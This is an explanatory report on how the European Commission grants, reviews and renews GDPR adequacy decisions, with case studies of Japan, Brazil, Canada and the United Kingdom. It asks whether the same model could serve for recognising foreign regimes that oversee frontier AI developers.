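# GDPR adequacy decisions as a template for recognizing equivalent foreign AI safety regimes

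## What is an adequacy decision, and why consider one for AI safety?

An adequacy decision is a formal finding by the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, that a country outside the EU protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The Commission makes these decisions under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and previously made them under an older directive. Once a decision is in force, companies and public bodies in the EU may send personal data to that country almost as if it were a member state. When the Commission added Brazil in January 2026, Joe Duball of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted sixteen earlier decisions. These cover Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States (for certain companies only) and the European Patent Organisation, an intergovernmental body.

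Lawmakers have begun to regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies release the same model in many countries at once, so several authorities may examine the same tests and paperwork. An authority that trusts another country's supervision could in principle rely on it, which would spare both authorities and developers the repeated work. Data protection law has an established procedure for this kind of reliance, with more than two decades of decisions, so it is a reasonable place to look for a template.

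### A payroll file on its way to Nairobi

Suppose an employer in Lyon hires a firm in Nairobi to run its payroll. Each month it sends the firm a file with names, salaries, bank details and sick days. Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data, and the Nairobi firm is a processor because it handles the data on the employer's instructions. Kenya is a third country. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance note *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* explains that the term means any country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

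While the file stays in France, the GDPR and other EU and French rules, backed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, protect the employees. They can complain to the French authority or go to court. Much of this protection may weaken once the file is in Nairobi. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, describes the dangers in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). A foreign state may claim more access to the data than is necessary in a democratic society, local law may contradict the GDPR, and enforcing rules or obtaining redress against a company outside the EU is hard.

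So the GDPR puts conditions on the export itself, in Chapter V (Articles 44 to 50). *Chapter V*, a page from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), gives the full text. Under Article 44, an export may not undermine the level of protection that the GDPR guarantees. The same applies to any later transfer, such as the Nairobi firm passing the file to a subcontractor in yet another country.

The EDPB considers data exported when someone subject to the GDPR makes it available to a separate controller or processor in a third country. The Lyon employer meets these criteria, and would still meet them if the file stayed on a server in France and a clerk in Nairobi only read it on a screen. An employee of the Lyon firm who opens the same file on her laptop during a business trip to Kenya exports nothing, because she is part of the company that already holds the data.

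No adequacy decision covers Kenya yet. The EU and Kenya concluded two years of technical talks in November 2026, but both must still go through their formal adoption procedures, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal*. Until then, the employer has to supply its own safeguards, most often standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the Commission has approved in advance. It also has to study Kenyan law, because a contract binds the Nairobi firm but not the Kenyan state. According to CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, an exporter that relies on such tools must assess the level of protection in the destination country before it sends any data, with the importer's help, and determine whether extra measures are necessary. A payroll department in Lyon therefore has to assess Kenyan surveillance law itself, as does every other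 French company with a supplier in Nairobi.

An adequacy decision would relieve all of them of that task. CNIL exempts exporters from the assessment wherever a decision covers the destination, and the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* likens transfers to such a country to transmissions within the EU. The Commission would instead assess Kenyan law once for all exporters, and would then have to monitor developments and review its finding at least every four years.

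The rest of the GDPR still applies. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that under the Brazilian decision, companies must still keep personal data secure, be transparent, and respect people's rights over their data. The Lyon employer would still need a proper contract with its processor and have to answer to CNIL if the file leaked.

### Who decides

The Commission proposes an adequacy decision, the EDPB gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states must approve the draft before the Commission adopts it. National data protection authorities, such as CNIL in France, supervise exporters and handle complaints from individuals.

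Two EU courts can strike down an adequacy decision. The General Court is the first to hear direct challenges to Commission decisions. Mondaq's Swedish legal commentary *Adekvansbeslutet för dataöverföringar mellan EU och USA utmanas* recounts that this court upheld the current decision on the United States in *Latombe*, which is now under appeal. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decides such appeals and also answers questions from national courts. It struck down both earlier decisions on the United States in its two *Schrems* judgments, and it requires foreign protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical.

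The EDPB has no such power. On 31 July 2026 it asked the Commission to review the American decision, after the US Supreme Court ruled on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices the participating companies. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) explains that the legal position stays the same unless the Commission amends or withdraws its decision or a court invalidates it.

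### Five ways of dealing with foreign rules

An adequacy decision is one of several ways a legal system can deal with differences between its own rules and those of other countries. Five of these ways are worth distinguishing because proposals for AI often conflate them.

The bluntest way to regulate a foreign firm is to apply one's own law to it. The EDPB gives the example of Maria, who lives in Rome and orders a dress from an online shop outside the EU. The shop has no office in Europe but deliberately sells to Europeans, so it must follow the GDPR, whatever the law in its own country. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to companies abroad that offer AI models on the European market.

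Under harmonisation, countries adopt the same rules, so there are no differences left to compare. The GDPR does this within the European Economic Area, where a single text applies in all 27 EU member states and three other countries. Harmonisation requires a great deal of prior agreement and, in the EU's case, a common legislature and court.

Under mutual recognition, two governments keep different rules but agree to accept each other's approvals, tests or rules. The EU and the United States have such an agreement for medicine factories that lets each side's regulators rely on the other's inspections.

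An equivalence finding does not require an agreement between jurisdictions. One jurisdiction examines another's rules and supervision, concludes that they achieve comparable results, and gives that conclusion legal effect at home. An adequacy decision is a finding of this kind. The EU and Brazil recognised each other in the same week, and their joint statement of January 2026 uses the term "mutual adequacy decisions", which can mislead. The law firm Kennedys notes in *EU - Brazil adequacy decisions* that these are legally two separate, unilateral acts, one by the Commission under the GDPR and one by the Brazilian authority under Brazilian law. Presumably either side could withdraw its own decision and the other's would remain in force.

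Other jurisdictions also make adequacy findings, and an IAPP survey updated in April 2025 shows that the results depend heavily on who is judging. Bahrain listed 83 countries as adequate, while Japan had recognised only the EU and the United Kingdom. Switzerland did not list Japan or South Korea, both of which the EU considers adequate.

The last way is to assess companies one at a time instead of assessing countries. A multinational can draw up binding corporate rules for moving personal data within its own group and submit them to a European data protection authority for approval. Article 47 requires, among other things, that the rules bind every member of the group and give individuals enforceable rights. It also requires a member inside the EU to accept liability for breaches by members outside it, and the group to have procedures for audits and for reporting foreign laws that would undermine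 the rules. Approval covers only that group, whereas an adequacy decision can cover every company in a country.

### What an AI authority would be relying on

The role of a foreign data protection supervisor is fairly clear. Oversight of frontier AI is newer and less settled, but most of the laws and voluntary codes share the same elements. A developer writes a risk framework, which sets out the severe harms it looks for (such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks) and what it will do if a model turns out to be capable of them. Model evaluations test for those capabilities. Incident reports notify an authority when something has gone wrong. Audits let outsiders check whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. The last element is enforcement by an authority that can demand documents, impose fines or, in some regimes, take a model off the market.

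The EU's version applies to what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

A developer in California that offers its model in Europe falls under those rules and under a 2025 California statute, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to a state office. The model and the underlying tests are the same, but the definitions, forms and deadlines may differ. This duplicate compliance is the first problem that an equivalence finding is supposed to solve. In the payroll example, hundreds of exporters likewise each repeat an assessment that one authority could make for all of them. How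 much duplication costs frontier developers is an empirical question, and they are not small firms. The cost to the authorities may matter as much, since few people can judge a dangerous-capability test and two governments may be paying them to read the same results.

The second problem is regulatory arbitrage, where a company avoids strict rules by moving an activity to a jurisdiction with weaker ones. The GDPR counters it by requiring that data stay protected when it is transferred abroad, so the Lyon employer cannot escape its duties by choosing a country without a privacy law. An AI authority could likewise accept compliance with a foreign regime only if it has found that regime equivalent to its own, so a developer would gain nothing in that authority's market by moving somewhere with weaker rules. The prospect of recognition may also encourage other countries to raise their standards.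 The IAPP argues that countries have an incentive to keep their data protection authorities independent because independence is usually a criterion for adequacy, and notes that Japan set up its independent commission in 2016, three years before the EU's decision. However, it also reports that Argentina, which the EU has treated as adequate since the early 2000s, restructured its authority only after critics complained that it lacked independence.

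These two aims are in tension. If an authority sets a lower standard for recognition, it spares more developers from double work, but a developer can then enter the market from the weakest regime on the approved list, so recognition could create the loophole it was meant to close.

### The question, and two things one might copy

Put precisely, the question is whether one authority could examine another jurisdiction's oversight of frontier AI developers and declare that compliance there suffices here.

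Accepting compliance with foreign AI rules in place of domestic ones would go further than an adequacy decision does. Japan has an adequacy decision, which lifts the extra conditions on sending personal data there from Europe, but a Japanese online shop that sells to people in the EU must still obey the GDPR. AI rules mostly apply when a foreign developer offers its model on the domestic market, so an AI authority that accepted foreign compliance would have to stop applying part of its own law to that developer. This is a larger concession than the Commission has made to Japan or anyone else under Article 45.

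A legislator could copy either the GDPR's legal test or its procedure without the other. The test is essential equivalence, together with criteria such as the rule of law and an independent supervisor. The procedure includes an expert opinion, a vote by member states, a published decision, regular reviews and the possibility of going to court. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) borrows something like the test, but only for comparisons within EU law. It allows the Commission to limit certain AI Act duties where other EU product law gives equivalent or higher protection.

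Nigeria shows what can happen when an authority declares countries adequate without properly checking them against its own criteria. According to the IAPP, the country's data protection agency published a list of adequate countries, and a non-profit organisation sued because some of them lacked the data protection laws and independent authorities that Nigeria's regulation required. A federal court agreed in November 2023 and invalidated parts of the list. By then, a new statute had carried the list over into the new regime, and in the spring of 2025 the successor agency had still not corrected it.

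## How does the EU find a foreign country's data protection adequate?

The European Commission checks countries much more thoroughly than the Nigerian regulator does. Its findings run to 170 numbered paragraphs for Japan and 217 for Brazil. Article 45 of the GDPR sets out what the Commission must examine, what form its decision takes and what it must do afterwards. The UK government's legislation website reproduces the article as the EU adopted it, under the title *CHAPTER V Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*.

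### The nine paragraphs of Article 45

Under paragraph 1, exporters need no specific authorisation once a finding is in force. The Commission can recognise a whole country, a single territory or one or more specified sectors within it, or an international organisation.

Paragraph 2 lists three groups of factors the Commission must take into account. The first, by far the broadest, covers the rule of law, human rights, the country's legislation on defence, national security and criminal law, and public authorities' access to personal data. It also covers how the country applies these laws, what its courts have decided, what happens when a recipient passes data on to another country, and whether individuals can enforce their rights before an authority or a court. A country with an excellent privacy statute can therefore fail because of what its intelligence services are allowed to do. Surveillance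 was a central reason both earlier decisions on the United States were struck down.

The second group concerns supervision. The country needs at least one independent authority that functions effectively, has adequate enforcement powers, helps individuals exercise their rights and cooperates with its counterparts in the EU. The third group covers international commitments, such as binding conventions and membership of regional systems. For Brazil, the Commission took into account that the country ratified the American Convention on Human Rights in 1992 and is subject to the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

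Under paragraph 3, the Commission makes the finding through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying an EU law. The act must specify which territory and sectors it covers, name the foreign supervisor where there is one, and provide for a review at least every four years. Paragraph 4 also requires the Commission to monitor developments between reviews.

If the Commission learns that protection is no longer adequate, paragraph 5 requires it to repeal, amend or suspend the decision to the extent necessary. In urgent cases it can do so with immediate effect. The change is not retroactive, so transfers already made stay lawful. Paragraph 6 requires the Commission to consult the country about fixing the problem, and paragraph 7 lets exporters use other legal routes, such as standard contractual clauses. Paragraph 8 requires the Commission to publish a list of the jurisdictions it has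 found adequate and those that no longer are. Paragraph 9 keeps decisions under the old 1995 directive in force until the Commission amends, replaces or repeals them.

### What the assessors look for

Article 45 lists topics to consider but sets no threshold for adequacy. For more detail, the Commission turns to the *Adequacy Referential* (WP 254 rev.01, 2018) by the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. The referential remains in use, and the Commission cites it as guidance in its decision on Brazil, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026).

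The referential covers the content of the rules, their enforcement, and government access to data. On content, the foreign law needs counterparts to basic concepts such as "personal data" and "controller", though it can use other words. It must say on what grounds an organisation may process data, and bar it from reusing the data for an incompatible purpose. Organisations must keep data accurate and secure, delete it when they no longer need it, and tell people who is using their data and why. People must be able to see, correct and erase their data, and to object on compelling grounds to its use. A recipient may pass data on only to someone who is also bound by adequate rules, if necessary through a contract. Further requirements apply to sensitive data, direct marketing and automated decisions. The Working Party wants specific, enforceable provisions, so a general constitutional right to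 privacy does not satisfy any of these requirements.

On enforcement, the supervisor must neither seek nor accept instructions, and must be able to open investigations on its own initiative. Assessors should also consider its staff and budget. Organisations must be able to show that they comply, for example through records or impact assessments. Individuals need a way to pursue complaints quickly and without prohibitive cost, and to obtain compensation.

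Government access has four "essential guarantees", which apply to police and intelligence services alike:

- the authorities act on clear, precise and accessible rules;
- they can show that access is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate objective;
- an independent body oversees them;
- individuals have effective remedies.

The Article 29 Working Party says every third country must respect all four guarantees to be considered adequate. They are probably the closest thing in the referential to a pass-or-fail test, although people can disagree a lot about what counts as "proportionate".

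The Commission mostly judges a country's system as a whole rather than item by item. Japanese law, for example, does not distinguish between the duties of controllers and processors, a basic distinction in the GDPR. The Commission accepted this because every Japanese business that handles personal data bears all the duties. The disadvantage of this flexibility is that a candidate country cannot predict which shortcomings the Commission will tolerate, or how many.

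An AI authority that borrowed Article 45 would need to write its own referential, which may be harder than borrowing the article. The Working Party had twenty years of practice to draw on when it revised its first guidance on adequacy, published in 1998, while oversight of frontier AI has no comparable history.

### From first talks to adoption

Two cases give a fair idea of how long each step takes.

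| Step | Who can stop it | Japan | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and changes to foreign law | The Commission or the foreign government | January 2017 to July 2018 | Before September 2025 |
| Draft decision | The Commission | September 2018 | 5 September 2025 |
| EDPB opinion | Nobody (the opinion is advisory) | December 2018 | 4 November 2025 |
| Vote by member states' representatives | A qualified majority of member states | By January 2019 | By January 2026 |
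| Adoption | The Commission | 23 January 2019 | 26 January 2026 |

The procedure starts with exploratory talks, which Article 45 does not mention. The article sets no application procedure or deadline, and under paragraph 3 the Commission "may" make a finding, so a country can presumably wait indefinitely if the Commission is not interested. According to WilmerHale's *The European Commission Adopts Adequacy Decision on Japan* (2019), the talks with Japan reached agreement in principle after about a year. HSF Kramer's *Japan adequacy decision adopted by the EU Commission* (2019) dates the end of the negotiations to 17 July 2018, about eighteen months after they began.

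Trade policy may affect which countries get the Commission's attention. WilmerHale attributes the "strong political will" behind the Japanese decision to a trade agreement that was due to take effect on 1 February 2019, nine days after the Commission adopted the decision. The Brazilian decision, whose date is given in eucrim's *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, came nine days after the EU signed its agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. The Commission says in *Questions & Answers on the Japan adequacy decision* (2019) that privacy "is not a commodity to be traded". The dates don't contradict this, since a trade deal can speed up an assessment without lowering the standard, but they can't show that the standard was unaffected.

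The foreign country usually has to change something during the talks, so its own legislature, government or regulator can delay the process. Brazil passed its data protection law, the LGPD, in 2018. It created a data protection authority (the ANPD) in 2019 and made it independent in 2022. A further decree upgraded the authority's status on 17 September 2025, twelve days after the Commission launched the formal procedure.

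Once the Commission has a draft, the EDPB gives its opinion. Under the referential, the Commission should give the EDPB exhaustive documentation, including relevant correspondence, so that it can form its own view. The EDPB took two months to give its opinion on Brazil and about three on Japan. It cannot block a decision, but its questions can affect the text. In the Japanese case, it asked whether the regulator's guidelines bind companies. The regulator replied that Japanese courts rely on the guidelines and that it knew of no case of a court diverging from them. The Commission cited this reply in its final decision.

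Only the member states can block the Commission's draft decision. Their representatives vote on it in a committee under the EU's "examination procedure". If a qualified majority (at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population) opposes the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it as it stands, but it can amend the text or turn to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the Commission can usually adopt the draft.

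The European Parliament has less power. It delivered an opinion on Japan in December 2018 (Agence Europe, *Commission formally adopts its data protection adequacy decision with Japan*). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can at any time ask the Commission to maintain, amend or withdraw a decision if they think it exceeds the Commission's powers, but the Commission does not have to comply.

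After adoption, the decision binds every authority in the member states, including the independent data protection authorities. If CNIL, the French data protection authority, concluded that Brazilian protection was inadequate, it could not disregard the decision. French law would have to let it bring its objections before a national court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

In both cases the formal phase took less than five months. The negotiation with Japan took more than three times as long and involved only the two sides. The EDPB and the member states receive a draft only after the Commission has told the foreign government that it expects to find the country's data protection adequate, so they can probably improve a finding more easily than they can prevent one.

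### Japan: closing the gaps for European data only

Japan had brought its law closer to the EU's before the talks began. A 2015 reform of its Act on the Protection of Personal Information gave people enforceable rights and put an independent regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), in charge of the whole Act. Several gaps remained, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.1.2019* (2019) goes through them one at a time. They are easier to follow if we imagine the employer in Lyon sending its payroll file to a firm in Tokyo instead of Nairobi.

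The file shows which employees pay trade union dues. Japanese law gives extra protection to data such as race, creed and medical history, but its list did not include trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, all of which the GDPR treats as sensitive.

Suppose the Tokyo firm plans to delete the file after four months. Under Japanese law, people had no right to see or correct data due for deletion within six months, or to have an organisation stop using it. The PPC explained that this exemption was meant to encourage companies to keep data for as short a time as possible. But the Lyon employees would have lost important rights because of the deletion date.

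Next, the firm shares the file with another Japanese company. The second company was in principle free to choose a new purpose for the data, so the link to the original purpose (paying salaries) could disappear.

The firm might also remove the names and treat the file as anonymous. Japanese law accepted this even if someone could still reverse the process, and most of the usual safeguards then stopped applying. Under the GDPR, data remain personal if someone can still link them to a person.

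Lastly, the firm could send the file to a subcontractor in a third country on terms that might not preserve the European level of protection.

The PPC closed these gaps with five "Supplementary Rules", which cover only data that arrive from the EU under the adequacy decision. Companies must treat the three missing categories as sensitive. The individual rights apply no matter how soon the company intends to delete the data. Every later recipient in Japan may use the data only for the purpose for which they left the EU, unless the individual consents to a change. Data count as anonymous only if the company has made re-identification impossible for anyone, which includes destroying the key. Apart from a few statutory exceptions, such as protecting someone's life, the company may send data on to another country only if the individual gives informed consent, the PPC has recognised that country,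 or a contract or similar binding arrangement provides equivalent protection.

This last rule excludes transfers based only on the Cross Border Privacy Rules of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, under which individual companies obtain certification. The Commission considered the scheme's protection "clearly of a lower level", partly because it does not bind the exporter and importer to each other. Only two Japanese companies held the certification at the time.

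Japan did all this without a new act of parliament. On 12 June 2018, the cabinet gave the PPC the power to adopt stricter rules for data from particular foreign countries, and the PPC adopted the Supplementary Rules three days later. The PPC and the courts can enforce them like the Act. A Japanese company's data on its Japanese customers still gets only the ordinary protection of the Act. To comply with the Supplementary Rules, the company has to know which of its records came from the EU for as long as it holds them, for example by tagging them or storing them in a separate database.

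The Supplementary Rules bind companies, so they do not cover government access to data. For that, the Commission relied on written assurances from the Japanese government, which include a new complaint procedure. A person in the EU who suspects that Japanese authorities have misused their data can complain to the PPC, directly or through their own data protection authority. They do not have to be a suspect in an investigation or show that they were under surveillance. The PPC contacts the authorities concerned, which must give it the information it needs. Authorities that broke the rules must remedy the violation, including by deleting any unlawfully collected data. The PPC checks that they have done so before it closes the case, then informs the complainant of the outcome and helps with any further action in the Japanese courts.

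The Commission had detailed evidence about Japan's legal texts but less about how the protections work in practice. Japanese police can ask a company to hand over data voluntarily, without a warrant, and the Commission considered this acceptable partly because companies are free to refuse. Its evidence that they do refuse included a 2017 transparency report from LINE, the country's most popular messaging app. Many other findings rest on explanations from the PPC and the ministries, which are part of the government the Commission was assessing. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody knows Japanese administrative practice better, but it leaves the Commission dependent on Japanese officials being candid.

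The Japan decision also does not cover transfers to public bodies. According to Inside Privacy, it excludes media, academic, religious and political organisations when they process data for those purposes.

Rules that apply only to the partner's data are an attractive precedent for AI because they let a government satisfy a foreign authority without rewriting its law for everyone at home. This approach is harder to apply to AI, because a company can tag a payroll record as European, but a developer usually trains one model for many markets. Extra duties to report incidents to a European authority could work like the Supplementary Rules, but extra requirements for training or testing a model would in practice apply to it everywhere.

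### Recognition in both directions

Alston & Bird reported that the PPC designated the EU as equivalent under Article 24 of the Japanese Act on the same day the Commission adopted its decision. SCL's *EU-Japan data adequacy decision adopted* (2019) describes this as the first mutual recognition between the EU and a third country. Japan had its own reason to want mutual recognition, because Article 24 generally prohibits companies from sending personal data abroad without the individual's consent, and recognition of the destination is one of the exceptions.

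Recognising a country can also make the EU depend on that country's later decisions. The Supplementary Rules allow European data to be sent from Japan to any country that the PPC has recognised, including one that the EU would reject. In January 2019 this risk was theoretical, because the PPC had not yet recognised any country and was considering only the European Economic Area. The Commission promised to monitor further decisions and to act if they weakened protection. By 2025 Japan had added only the United Kingdom, which the EU also considers adequate.

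Brazil's data protection law exempts certain data that originate in a country Brazil considers adequate. Read broadly, this would have meant that once Brazil recognised the EU as adequate, European data in Brazil lost the protection of the law that the Commission had assessed. The ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, has ruled out this reading in a binding regulation. The exemption now covers only the return of data to the country they came from, and only if that country's law applies to the data.

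### Canada and Brazil

The Commission can recognise part of a country, as it did with Canada. Its Canadian decision covers only recipients subject to the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the country's privacy law for commercial organisations. If an employer in Lyon sent a staff file to a payroll company in Toronto, the decision would normally cover the transfer, but it would not if the employer sent the same file to a Canadian government department. The CNPD advises exporters to check that their activities and the data they send fall within a decision's scope before they rely on it.

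The Commission's decision of 26 January 2026 on Brazil is broader than its decision on Japan, which covers only businesses. The Brazilian decision covers transfers to all controllers and processors subject to the LGPD, including public bodies, and does not rely on a separate set of rules for European data. As eucrim notes, it does not extend to transfers exclusively for public security or law enforcement.

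The Brazilian authority recognised the EU's data protection as adequate in Resolution No. 32, which also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and the EU's own institutions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Agency adopted Resolution No. 32*. Digital Policy Alert dates the resolution to 26 January, while JD Supra's *Mutual adequacy between the EU and Brazil* gives 27 January, the day both sides announced their decisions.

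The Brazilian decision has no expiry date, unlike the one for the United Kingdom. The Commission will first review it after four years, the longest interval that Article 45 allows. In the referential, however, the Working Party recommended reviewing an entirely new decision "rather soon" and adjusting the interval afterwards. For the review, the Commission has to meet the Brazilian authorities, let representatives of the EDPB's members attend, and publish a report.

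If protection appears to be weakening before then, the Commission must first inform the Brazilian authorities and give them a reasonable deadline to respond. If they do not fix the problem, it can start the procedure to suspend or repeal all or part of the decision, or to attach conditions. It can also start this procedure if Brazil does not cooperate and the Commission cannot tell whether protection is still adequate. This last power would be useful in any AI version, because a foreign regulator could otherwise keep its recognition by withholding unfavorable information.

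### The current list

As of early October 2026, seventeen adequacy decisions are in force. The European Commission's website lists decisions for sixteen jurisdictions, including Brazil, and for the European Patent Organisation, which its patent office says is the first international organisation to receive one.

| Jurisdiction | Date of decision | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Andorra, Argentina, Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland, Uruguay | Under the 1995 directive | Varies by decision |
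| Canada | Under the 1995 directive | Commercial organisations |
| Japan | 23 January 2019 | Businesses, with exceptions |
| United Kingdom | 28 June 2021, renewed 19 December 2025 | General transfers and, in a separate decision, law enforcement |
| South Korea | 17 December 2021 | General transfers |
| United States | 10 July 2023 | Companies in the Data Privacy Framework |
| European Patent Organisation | 15 July 2025 | The organisation itself |
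| Brazil | 26 January 2026 | Controllers and processors subject to the LGPD |

Of these, only the United Kingdom has a finding for exchanges between police and other law enforcement authorities, which fall under a separate EU directive. The Commission originally made eleven of the seventeen findings before the GDPR, under the older law and without the 2018 referential.

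## How consistent have the findings been, and what happens after they are granted?

The eleven older findings stayed in force when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. The Commission had made all of them before the Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that adequacy means essential equivalence, so it had to check whether the eleven countries and territories still qualified under this stricter test.

### The 2024 review

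The check took more than five and a half years. In January 2024 the Commission published a short report and a more detailed staff document, and kept all eleven findings. *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?* (Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan, 2025) compared the results with the concerns the Article 29 Working Party had raised when the Commission first assessed these places. It found evidence of law reform in all eleven, but also that several of the old gaps remained.

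In 2001, the Working Party encouraged Canada to introduce specific protection for sensitive data. It also wanted contracts or comparable safeguards whenever a Canadian company passed European data on to another country. By 2024, Canada had some regulatory guidance on which data count as sensitive but, according to Lynskey and colleagues, still imposed only transparency duties on onward transfers. New Zealand's position on sensitive data was similar. Israel had not yet put its reforms into statute, but the Commission still found it adequate.

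The Commission treated Japan more strictly, requiring it to add the three missing categories of sensitive data before it would adopt Japan's adequacy decision. New applicants apparently have to close gaps that countries already on the list can leave open.

The Commission also did not formally ask the EDPB for an opinion on the review. The GDPR provides for one when the Commission assesses whether a country "no longer ensures" adequate protection. The Commission seems to have concluded that it needs no opinion if it thinks protection is still adequate. On that reading, the EDPB has a formal say only once the Commission suspects a problem. The EDPB's chair later wrote to the Commission that the review had not covered the criteria in the referential consistently across the eleven countries, and asked it to describe each assessment more fully in future.

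When every country passes, it may be because the countries have kept up with EU standards or because the Commission was reluctant to fail any of them. Both are probably true to some extent, since the reforms suggest the first explanation and the Canadian gaps suggest the second.

### Has the Commission ever withdrawn a decision?

*Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club*, by Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues (2025), counts seventeen grants of adequacy between 2000 and 2023. Fifteen are still in force, and the Court of Justice struck down the other two, both of which covered the United States. The Commission therefore appears never to have used its power under Article 45 to end a finding permanently, although it has withdrawn equivalence findings in finance.

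The member states have not used their power to block adequacy decisions either. According to Lynskey and colleagues, the committee that votes on drafts met 25 times between the GDPR's entry into force and April 2025, and it has never blocked one.

The power to withdraw an adequacy finding may still have an effect, because a government may quietly fix its law while in talks with the Commission to avoid a public dispute. But withdrawal would force everyone who sends personal data to that country to find another legal basis, and it would offend a partner government. The Commission therefore has good reasons to put it off, and a mediocre finding can last for decades if nothing forces a decision.

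### The United Kingdom's expiry date

The British decisions differ in that they lapse unless the Commission renews them. When the UK left the EU, its data protection law was still very close to the GDPR, but its government was now free to change it, so the two decisions of June 2021 were due to expire after four years. The Commission left out data used for immigration control because British law allowed officials to restrict people's rights over such data, including the right to see it, and campaigners were challenging this exemption in court.

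The deadline had some influence on British politics. A House of Lords committee examined the consequences of losing adequacy. In *Written Evidence (DAT0013)*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology assured the committee that the government's planned reforms were compatible with keeping adequacy. In *EU–UK Data Adequacy Decisions Renewed*, the law scholar Karen Mc Cullagh writes that the committee told ministers in October 2024 to make renewal their immediate priority in data protection. The Secretary of State confirmed that it was a priority.

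Parliament had not finished the Data (Use and Access) Act as the expiry date approached, so the Commission extended both decisions by six months, to 27 December 2025. This gave the Commission time to assess the new law, according to *Adequacy*, a page from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. The Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025, and the Commission launched the renewal procedure in July, as reported in SCL's *European Commission starts process to maintain free and safe data flows* (2025).

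Lynskey and colleagues think the British Act weakens individual rights substantially. Under the GDPR, a smart doorbell maker that wants to use its recordings to help catch burglars has to weigh that interest against the interests of the people it films. The Act lists "recognised legitimate interests", including catching offenders, for which the company can skip this balancing if the processing is necessary. Under a second list, certain new uses of data count as compatible with the original purpose, even if the people concerned would never have expected them.

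They also criticise a 2024 change to British surveillance law that created a new warrant for bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The intelligence services do not need a judge's prior approval in urgent cases or for some categories of data. Lynskey and colleagues consider this incompatible with the Court of Justice's case law on prior independent authorisation.

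The EDPB gave its opinions in October 2025. According to Mc Cullagh, it wanted the Commission to closely watch the regulator's new governance, the Secretary of State's new powers, and the looser rules on automated decisions. On 19 December 2025 the Commission renewed both decisions until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. The renewed decisions also cover immigration data, because the UK had added safeguards to its immigration exemption in 2022 and 2024, such as a case-by-case assessment. The Commission had therefore withheld recognition for one type of data until the law improved, while other data continued to flow.

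Open Rights Group (2026), the British campaign group that brought the immigration cases, welcomed the new expiry date because it doubts the British leadership's commitment to the rule of law and human rights.

The Commission's adequacy findings for the UK expire unless it renews them, whereas its other findings stand until it ends them. Parliament therefore had a fixed date to worry about while it was changing the law. It is hard to say how much difference the date made, since the Commission postponed it when it became inconvenient and then renewed the decisions despite the EDPB's concerns. An expiry date would probably suit AI oversight, because both the foreign rules and the models can change a lot within a year or two. But it would put pressure on the other government only if the authority were willing to let a finding lapse.

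### Trade, politics and weaker decisions

Most discussions of adequacy look only at the countries that succeeded. *EU adequacy assessments* (Mc Cullagh, 2025), a study in the *Common Market Law Review*, models the assessment process and applies the model to successful and unsuccessful cases under both the old directive and the GDPR. Mc Cullagh found that trade considerations had historically led the Commission to adopt some decisions that fell short of EU standards. The process has since become more streamlined and the criteria stricter, but the Commission still applies them inconsistently.

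Lynskey and colleagues studied who makes the assessment by comparing eighteen adequacy decisions with the matching opinions of the Working Party or the EDPB. They recorded the same features of each in a database. Under the old directive, the Working Party dealt with foreign authorities directly. For example, it questioned New Zealand's privacy commissioner and wrote to Israel about points that needed reform. Today the Commission gathers the information itself. The EDPB gave its opinion on the Data Privacy Framework eleven months after the American and Commission presidents had announced an agreement in principle.

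They also found that the Commission disagreed with the EDPB and the courts on some points of law, including whether Chapter V applies when the foreign recipient is already subject to the GDPR, like the online shop that sells dresses to Italians. The Commission appears to think it does not, so the exporter would need neither an adequacy decision nor a special contract. The EDPB disagrees, and the General Court repeated the EDPB's definition of a transfer in a recent case, *Bindl v Commission*.

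Still, the Commission may be right when it disagrees with the EDPB. The EDPB also had concerns about bulk data collection under the Data Privacy Framework, but the General Court upheld the framework's adequacy decision in *Latombe*. The EU courts have so far struck down only adequacy decisions for the United States, so nobody knows how the Canadian one would fare.

The Commission has been fairly open about the role of politics. In 2017 it published four criteria for choosing which countries to talk to: commercial ties, the volume of data flows, the country's role as a privacy pioneer in its region, and the overall political relationship. It essentially argues that these criteria only determine which countries it assesses, and that a country must still meet the legal standard to pass. Its 2024 report also argued that an adequacy decision is a foundation for closer cooperation and further convergence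 rather than an "end point". On that view, the Commission can achieve more by keeping an imperfect partner on the list and pressing for reform than by removing it. Ferracane and colleagues add that the Commission's justice department, which handles adequacy, is much better insulated from business lobbying than the trade department.

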